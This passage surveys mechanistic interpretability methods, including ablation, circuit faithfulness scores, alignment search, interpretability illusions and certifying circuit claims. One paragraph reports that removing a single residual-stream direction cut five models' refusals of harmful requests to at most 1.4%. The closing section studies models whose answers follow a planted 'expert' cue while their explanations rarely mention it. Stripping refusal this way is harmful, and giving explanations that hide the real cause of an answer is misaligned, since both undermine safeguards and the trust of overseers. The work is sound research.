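Gong and colleagues also found that the more name-copying heads they removed, the more the backups responded. That fits a proportional response, although several backups with different thresholds could produce the same pattern.

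As a group, the backup heads initially contributed 0.57, so they were not fully dormant. A counterweight can also support the correct answer in normal operation. If its baseline is high enough, its contribution is positive at a dose of 1 even though γ is negative. It helps less while the main heads are active.

Counterweights better explain the graded-dose results for most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Their evidence covers one kind of true-or-false question and one circuit in a small model, so self-repair may work differently elsewhere. Under both accounts, ablation can understate a component's importance, because the measured damage is what remains after other components have responded.

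Swaps have this problem too. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component also includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects, a component whose importance depends on others can appear irrelevant or more important than it is.

### How the ablation affects a circuit's score

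Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warned in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor choices in the ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

Researchers later retested the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole heads or individual connections, whether they used mean or resample ablation, and which positions in the sentence they intervened on. Depending on the combination, the circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

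The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's average gives 80%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

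Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because its designers had compiled it from a program. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so a circuit must include this connection to pass the test. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so a circuit can pass without including the connection.

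This explained why three automated methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail. The methods used resample ablation or approximations to it, but earlier researchers had judged them against a circuit that included everything needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit needed under resample ablation, all three could recover it perfectly.

They concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit must perform. Zero ablation is suitable for finding everything GPT-2 needs to name the indirect object, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences is suitable for finding how it chooses between the names.

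### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores of 87% and 60% for the same circuit don't necessarily conflict if different ablations measure different things. But researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit with the higher score is the better one.

They started with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models. To create alternatives, they replaced between one component and 75% of the components in a circuit with others from outside it, keeping the size the same. (In three of the tasks, the components they counted were connections.) They then gave each circuit two scores:

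- **Faithfulness:** how closely the circuit's probabilities for each possible answer match the full model's, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
- **Behaviour:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, always under resample ablation.

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a range of years, and the behaviour score was instead the share of completions later than the starting year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has the lower behaviour score. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs.

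| Task and comparison | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing acronyms, two altered circuits | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Completing Python documentation, two altered circuits | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Indirect objects, two altered circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Indirect objects, published circuit and an altered one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |

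On Greater-Than, zero ablation did worse than chance at ranking pairs of circuits. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher faithfulness gave on average 25.5 percentage points fewer correct completions than its rival. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions, mean ablation misranked about nine times as many pairs as zero ablation did.

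The next comparison used circuits produced by four automated methods. Under resample ablation, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method. The two circuits in a misranked pair usually behaved similarly, differing by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The similarity of the candidates may partly explain the larger share of mistakes.

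Geng and colleagues also measured faithfulness by the difference in logits and the difference in probabilities between correct and incorrect answers. But for the automated methods, both formulas misranked about as many pairs as the original score under resample ablation.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues suggest that these mistakes arise partly from what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but ablation alters the inputs they receive from outside it.

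Suppose a component adds a task signal of 0 or 1 to a constant 5 from elsewhere in the network, and fires when the total exceeds 5.5. If a circuit includes this component but not the source of the constant, zeroing everything outside the circuit removes the 5. The component then never fires, and a circuit that relies on it would look useless. A circuit built on a rougher shortcut that does not need the constant could score higher, even if the full network mostly relies on the first component.

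Resample ablation would preserve the constant, but an activation that is natural for the donor prompt may not fit with the other activations on the base prompt.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

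This shows that the altered inputs can cause misranking, but 96% is not an estimate of how often they do, because the researchers selected the pairs and tried up to 50 random restorations on each. With that many attempts, some reversals may be easy to find. A natural comparison would be how often the same search makes faithfulness reverse a correct ranking.

Restoring signals can't simply replace the usual test either, because the restored signals come from the full model and may provide information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

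The behaviour score has a related weakness, because it also depends on resample ablation. It favours faithfulness under resample ablation over the other two versions, since both measures alter the circuit's inputs in the same way. The low error rates in the first column of the table are therefore not independent evidence that resample ablation finds the right mechanism.

The standard of comparison can also suffer from context distortion. The published circuit for Python documentation matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time. The circuit may be incomplete, or it may work poorly with inputs from other prompts, and the behaviour score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit that matches the full model's answers may not be the mechanism the model uses.

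## When does a swap mislead?

A swap can change a network's output exactly as an explanation predicts even though the explanation is false. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

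The third value carries the input to the output. The first value also varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second value would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0.

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers may swap along a direction instead of swapping single neurons. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and an activation's coordinate along it is the dot product of the two. The swap replaces that coordinate with the donor's and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

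new activation = base + (v · donor − v · base) × v

If the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the first two axes, and the activations have coordinates 1/√2 and 5/√2 along it. Replacing the base's coordinate with the donor's therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation.

| What the researcher swaps | New hidden values | Output |
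|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Judged by the output, the last swap is as successful as the swap of the third value. But it works by combining the first value's difference between the inputs with the second value's influence on the output, which the network keeps separate. Makelov and colleagues call the first value's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

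### A direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The direction is in an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the heads that copy the name. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

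They trained one direction in this layer, and another in the residual stream just after it, to carry the order of the two names. The donor sentences had the names in the opposite order. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference would mean that the two names had equal logits on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
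| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the original name, so the layer wasn't passing on the order of the names. Swapping only the trained direction still had a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. The effect of the direction in the residual stream didn't depend mainly on such a part.

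The researchers also trained a direction in an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect on the logit difference was even larger. A usable direction can therefore exist because of a layer's position in the network, regardless of what the layer has learned.

The same pattern appeared with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping along a trained direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

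### Is the direction an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed on the measurements but rejected the label. Their search reached an interchange accuracy of 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything. A large relative fall in the logit difference can also leave behaviour unchanged, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

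Makelov and colleagues had argued, reasonably, that several components usually contribute to a behavior, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. But a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would not have accepted this direction. The results on facts don't have this weakness, since many of those swaps did change the answer. However, Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the donor's answer, and doubt it would work for other facts.

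They also argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject good explanations. In the three-value network, the third value's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, and the output is 5. The suspicious direction also keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The check therefore doesn't single out the suspicious direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer writes 768 numbers instead of one.

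The suspicious direction also looks less strange in other coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that we can describe the network using three new axes, the first of which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The coordinate along that axis is x/√2, and the output multiplies it by √2 to get x. One of the other two coordinates varies but doesn't affect the output. The other could affect the output, but it is always 0. The new description gives the same output as the original one for every input.

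The disagreement is therefore about which parts of a network an explanation should treat as units. Wu and colleagues compare the three-value network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. On this view, the MLP layer may contain two signals that normally cancel, and a swap along one direction reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues treat whole layers and attention heads as the natural units because they do different kinds of work. They think it more likely that the layer plays no part than that it carries two strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

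The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues' view of what the layer has learned. If a random layer also contains such a direction, finding one in the trained layer is little evidence that training put it there. Wu and colleagues are still right that the direction lets a researcher partly control the output.

### How a search finds the direction

Both groups used distributed alignment search, a method for finding the directions that hold a variable of a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

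Their example is a network that answers yes if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. The two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and the network answers yes if the units add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for p = 0 and q = 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for p = q = 1.

Suppose a researcher thinks the first unit holds p. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 should then change the answer to yes, but the sum is only 1.54, so the answer remains no. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer becomes yes.

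In a larger network, the researcher doesn't know the rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the base and donor activations, replace the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjust the rotation to reduce the error, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
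4. Repeat for many pairs, then measure interchange accuracy on new ones.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The search found directions for the two comparisons with 100% interchange accuracy.

It also reached 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the directions held the two words separately. The intended variable was the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so a perfect score was compatible with either explanation.

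### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a limited kind of mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the search may use any invertible function, meaning one that the researcher can reverse to recover the original activation.

The four-phrase network shows the danger. Suppose one of its layers holds two numbers, the finished verdict v = s × t and the marker t for "not", and the output copies v. A researcher wants to show instead that the layer holds the tone of the word, s, and that a later step multiplies it by t. The researcher uses this mapping:

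(v, t) → (v × t, t)

Because t is either +1 or −1, v × t equals s. The researcher replaces s with the donor's tone, s′, and reverses the mapping, which gives (s′ × t, t). The network copies the first number and outputs s′ × t, as the false explanation predicts. All 16 swaps succeed, but the multiplication happens in the researcher's mapping, not in the later part of the network.

A swap along a single direction can't make all of the false explanation's predictions come true. The explanation predicts that swapping "not bad" into "good" and swapping "good" into "not bad" both change the output from +1 to −1. Along any one direction, those two swaps change v by equal and opposite amounts, so they can't both lower it. Swapping both dimensions together also contradicts the false explanation, because it brings in the donor's verdict.

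Sutter and colleagues proved a general result. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some invertible mapping makes the algorithm's predictions correct for every swap, including swaps of several variables, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
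- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if each input has its own activation, a flexible mapping can recover the input from the activation and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, reversing the mapping only has to produce an activation that leads to the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

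If we ignore rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs. Méloux and colleagues found several perfect mappings in tiny networks, and the theorem goes further because it covers every algorithm that solves the task.

### Untrained networks that pass

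The theorem doesn't show that a search will find the mapping from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared rotations with a flexible mapping, a small reversible neural network.

On the task with four objects, rotations scored much worse in the network's third layer than in its first, which could suggest where the network stores each comparison. But with the flexible mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The flexible mapping also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

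They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The flexible mapping reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that can do the task and these untrained models can't.

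The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With the most flexible mapping, interchange accuracy was already nearly perfect before then and stayed so. With rotations, it rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task and approached 100% only at the end of training.

The search could not fit everything. On the task with four objects, an algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mapping was too small, because the layer seemed to contain the information. In another experiment on the indirect-object task, a mapping trained on one set of names failed on different names.

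Testing on new names is therefore a useful but incomplete defence, because the flexible mappings in the main experiments worked on new examples of the kind they had been trained on, even when the models themselves were untrained.

### What a rotation can justify

If the mapping is restricted to rotations, a false explanation can fail the test. A rotation can't multiply two numbers or compare two names, so it can't compute as much of the algorithm itself. The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store variables along directions or in flat subspaces of their activations. Researchers have found many such variables, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in other ways.

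The close match between rotation scores and the model's learning suggests that rotations measure something real on this task. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

The next layer usually starts by computing weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a variable stored along a direction without decoding it first. This makes a successful rotation more informative than a successful flexible mapping. But restricting the search to rotations doesn't protect against dormant directions, since the one in the three-value network is also linear. A failed rotation is ambiguous too, because the network may store the variable in a non-linear form.

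### Activations that never occur naturally

The activation (3, 2, 1) cannot occur in the three-value network's normal operation because the second value is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues studied how far interventions push activations outside their natural range (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025).

Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. A researcher takes the base activation (0, 1) and replaces its first coordinate with that of the donor (1, 0). The result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some coordinate swaps will produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a rectangular box aligned with the coordinates.

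They also measured the shift for three methods used in practice: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, reconstructing activations from a learned set of features, and applying a version of distributed alignment search to a language model with 7 billion parameters. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other. These measurements give the size of the shift but not the share of individual swaps that are unnatural.

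A swap that produces an unnatural activation doesn't always mislead. Suppose two numbers always rise together, so that natural activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5). Swapping the second number can produce (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. If the output of later layers depends only on whether the second number is positive, it is the same for (5, 1) and (5, 5). The swap could still mislead someone who wanted to know how those layers compute whether the number is positive, so whether it misleads depends on the claim being tested.

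Grant and colleagues built a network to show a harmful case. The network answers A if the sum of three hidden units is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. They added the average difference between the classes to each B activation, which should turn it into an A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
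| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change as intended, but the first changes only because of unit 3. That unit never fires on a natural activation, so the first result does not show how the network normally recognises an A.

An ordinary swap can activate the same unit. Unit 3 adds the first two numbers in the activation and subtracts the last two, and the natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Copying the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and unit 3 fires with a value of 1. The answer is still A, so a researcher who checked only the output would not notice that unit 3 had fired.

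The effect may also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, and a context value that pushes towards it. The first shifted activation gives A, as intended, when the context value is 0, but it gives C when the value is 1, even though all four natural activations still give their usual answers.

### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

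Grant and colleagues propose adding a second goal to the search for directions. They work out which values the algorithm's variables should have after each swap. They average natural activations that have those values and train the mapping to bring the swapped activation close to this average.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this goal a small weight reduced the shift without lowering interchange accuracy. On an artificial ten-class task, training on the new goal alone reduced a measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange accuracy was above 99% with either method, so it barely reflected the difference.

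When the researchers trained mappings on some classes and tested them on others, the mappings trained with the new goal did better. Across 30 runs, the size of the shift during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other classes.

This is promising evidence from a simple task, but the method reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike. Grant and colleagues also warn that a small shift can still activate a hidden route. The algorithm under test also determines which natural activations are averaged, so the target may be wrong if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

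An unnatural activation may be the only way to separate two explanations, even though it may also make the result harder to interpret, as context distortion does for circuit scores. In the small XOR network described earlier, a researcher could tell an OR gate from a copy only by creating a combination of activations that no normal input produces. The proposed method would have no natural examples of that combination to average.

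### Two inputs that always match

A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a false explanation that passes a formal test without any learned mapping. The network in the example has two inputs. It copies the first into a middle variable and then to the output, and does not use the second. The false explanation is that the network copies the second input.

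Suppose the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The test compares the network with each explanation, both in normal operation and after a researcher sets the middle variable to 0 or 1.

| Input and intervention | Network's output | "Copies the first" predicts | "Copies the second" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), middle variable set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
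| (1, 1), middle variable set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), not allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not allowed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two explanations agree on every allowed test, so the false one counts as a valid description of the network. Allowing either of the last two inputs is enough to reject the false explanation.

Testing on a wider set of inputs resolves this example, but it can't guarantee the right answer in general. A commenter on the post showed that, for any explanation that passes on a finite set of inputs, someone could build a network that behaves identically on that set but differently on one extra input. The post's author agreed. Only testing every possible input would rule this out, which is impractical for a language model.

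Another commenter suggested restricting the explanation to cases where the two inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make its predictions correct but not make it a good account of the mechanism. The author seems right if the aim is to learn which input the network uses. The restricted explanation may be enough for someone who only needs to predict the output when the inputs match.

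A swap can also show which explanation is right without a new input. The formal test intervenes only on the middle variable, but a researcher could take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor and swap a single input's value. Swapping only the first input's value changes the output to 1, while swapping only the second's leaves it at 0. Both swaps create a combination that never occurs among the allowed inputs, so a researcher who avoided all unnatural states could not tell the two explanations apart.

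## How should an experiment be designed to separate rival explanations?

Whether a swap can decide between two explanations depends on the donor, so a researcher should work out what each explanation predicts before choosing one. The design has four steps:

1. Write down the rival explanations, including dull ones, such as that the component does nothing or that it already holds the finished answer.
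2. List the feasible interventions and derive each rival's prediction for each of them.
3. Keep the interventions for which the predictions differ.
4. Before running anything, decide how many runs to do and which results would refute each rival.

In the four-phrase network, these steps lead to two swaps and one zero ablation.

Hu and colleagues suggest predicting when and where an effect should appear, as well as the final output. In their example from neuroscience, a mouse waits to make a movement while neurons on both sides of its motor cortex stay active. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. The first result alone would not have shown whether the silenced side recovered by itself or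 with help from the other.

Both of those interventions were ablations. They were enough to separate the rival explanations because the explanations differed on which parts of the network depend on which others, not on what the activity represents.

### Choosing a donor

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about a list, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Just before the model answers "tea", the residual stream at the last position might hold any of three things:

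- **Position:** which clause to look in (the fourth).
- **Name:** which person to look for (Tim).
- **Pointer:** a reference to the word "tea" itself.

The obvious donor is the same list with a question about Ann, but it is a weak test, because all three explanations predict "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the list as well:

| Donor | Position predicts | Name predicts | Pointer predicts |
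|---|---|---|---|
| Same list. What does Ann love? | ale | ale | ale |
| Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love? | jam | ale | pie |

In the second donor, Ann is in the second clause and the answer is "pie". In the base list, the second clause contains "jam", Ann's clause contains "ale", and "pie" also appears. If the swap does nothing, the answer stays "tea".

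Earlier studies had favored position, and the clearest evidence came from lists of two or three clauses. With 20 clauses, position controlled the answers of Google's Gemma-2-2b near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. An explanation that combined all three matched the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement, so each of the original explanations was partly right.

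The pointer explanation predicts "pie", but "pie" is also the donor's answer, which the model might already have computed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and concluded from a further experiment that the pointer exists. A donor whose answer is missing from the base list can separate the two possibilities, because the model would still output an answer it had already computed, but a pointer would have no target in the list.

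What a swap tests depends largely on the donor, so Mueller and colleagues fixed the donors for every base input in their benchmark to ensure that all methods are evaluated on the same swaps.

Finding a separating intervention by hand may be impossible when the rivals are large causal models. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given cost is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This holds even if every variable is 0 or 1, depends on at most two others and has the same cost to change. The search is manageable if the researcher changes only a few variables at a time. Nine interventions with two possible outcomes each can distinguish at most 512 groups of explanations, so 1,000 groups require at least ten in the worst case. In the audits of digit classifiers, always running the lowest-cost separating intervention had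 an average total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random probing.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A researcher who sets the threshold for success after seeing the results can nearly always find a claim that the results support. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold counts as failed and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

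*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, committed each prediction and threshold to version control before the relevant data existed or before the researchers had read them. It lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable, and never counts as a pass, if the measurement or the intervention failed its own validity check. The researchers also trained networks with three further random seeds and left them unexamined for a later test.

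Registering a prediction doesn't strengthen a weak test, because the rival explanations still share that prediction.

### How much evidence one run provides

Real networks rarely follow an explanation on every run, so a researcher also needs to know how many runs are enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* with a quantity they call the information distance.

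Suppose that only the position and name explanations are left for the list task. Suppose also that the model gives the answer its mechanism predicts in 80% of runs and the rival's answer in the other 20%. With the second donor in the table, "jam" is then four times as likely under position as under name, and "ale" is four times as likely under name. Statisticians measure evidence by the logarithm of this ratio. If position is right, the average evidence for it per run is

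0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.83

To accept the position explanation with at most a 5% risk of accepting it when it is false, the researcher needs evidence of about ln(1/0.05) = 3.0. At an average of 0.83 per run, that takes at least 3.0 / 0.83 = 3.6 runs on average. With the first donor, both explanations predict "ale" equally often, so the likelihood ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and no number of runs would provide evidence for either explanation over the other.

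In general, there are several possible interventions and many mechanisms that would make a claim false. The information distance is

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ), Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the true mechanism and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. The sum is over the available interventions, wₐ is the share of runs that use intervention a, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per run calculated above. D* is the evidence per run against the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the runs among the interventions in the best way.

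He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for accepting a claim that has at most a probability α of accepting it if it is false, however long the experiment runs. They prove two main results:

- If D* = 0, no certificate can accept the claim with a probability above α, whatever the number of runs.
- If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α) / D* runs on average.

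They also prove that a researcher who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

One example compares a recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, with a chain that has no feedback. Two updates after any input, both systems give each output with exactly the same probability, so input-output tests at that delay have an information distance of zero. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 between them after about 17 runs.

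But more recording isn't always enough. In a network with two unrecorded units, the data depended only on the product of those units' reliabilities, so longer recording could not separate the two. Setting one of the units a single time removed the ambiguity.

### The cost of a claim about a circuit

He and colleagues then applied the theory to circuits. They swapped a set of components and recorded how often the network gave the donor's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components for which this success rate exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.

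Networks with the same accuracy often had different circuit sizes. Thirty small recurrent networks tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, but ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed only two each. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

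The cost of establishing such a claim depends on how far the success rate is above the threshold. In one version of a recurrent network, the best set of at most three units succeeded in 94% of swaps. The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false has a success rate of 90%, so

D* = 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) = 0.0102

With α = 0.05, the minimum is 3.0 / 0.0102, or about 293 swaps. The certificate took a median of 1,280 swaps, partly because it had to find a good set among 42 candidates. With a success rate of 91%, the minimum rises to 5,230 and the median to 22,500. For small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed.

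Certifying the best three heads in GPT-2 small took a median of 93,916 swaps because they succeed in only 90.5% of swaps, barely above the threshold. For another model, whose best pair succeeded in 97.5%, the median was 391.

A common shortcut is to test every candidate on the same prompts and report the best one, but the best of many candidates tends to have been lucky on those prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

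### What 220 certified claims assert

In a final test, He and colleagues used seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They searched for promising sets of heads and used a pilot to predict how many swaps each claim would require. They recorded the claims and predictions before running the certificates on fresh prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of these the number of swaps was within the predicted range. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample.

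Each claim is that some set of at most k attention heads passes a particular test. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt, but replaces the heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a donor prompt. The set passes if the model ranks the donor prompt's answer above the base prompt's answer in more than a stated share of prompt pairs.

It is reasonable to conclude from that result that this set of heads carries the answer, but that is a weaker claim than saying the network runs this algorithm. On the indirect-object task, the base and donor differed only in which name was repeated. This changes both the repeated name and its position, so the swaps only weakly separate the name and position explanations of the S-Inhibition Heads. All three heads found in GPT-2 small are of this type. If both explanations predict the donor's answer equally often, the information distance between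 them is zero for this set of swaps.

The claims also give only an upper limit on circuit size. A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set that works, but has to rule out every pair to show that two are not. This took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps in the models where He and colleagues did it. They established the exact size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the circuit had two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

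One ablation experiment removed a single direction from the residual stream of each of five models, which cut their refusal rates on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on these directions, but they could represent harmfulness, a decision to refuse or something else that leads to refusal.

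### Scrambled labels as a control

An intervention can have the expected effect for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes comparing every favourable result with a control that uses the same procedure but removes the specific information under test.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. The written explanations are consistent with two accounts, one in which the computation that produces the explanation uses the cue without mentioning it, and another in which it constructs reasons from the answer alone.

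Early tests seemed to favor the first account, but one such result was not evidence that the explanation used the expert's choice. Pasting activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, and activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Activations from almost any run might therefore have had this effect.

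For the main test, Eftekharizadeh found directions that represented the option named in the cue, at the last token of the question. These directions captured the cue very well, accounting for 94% to 97% of the variation between the activations for different cues. The test then made two edits at that same place:

- **Erasing** removes the activation's component along the direction, to see whether the explanation needs it.
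- **Replacing** inserts the component from a prompt in which the expert names another option, to see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

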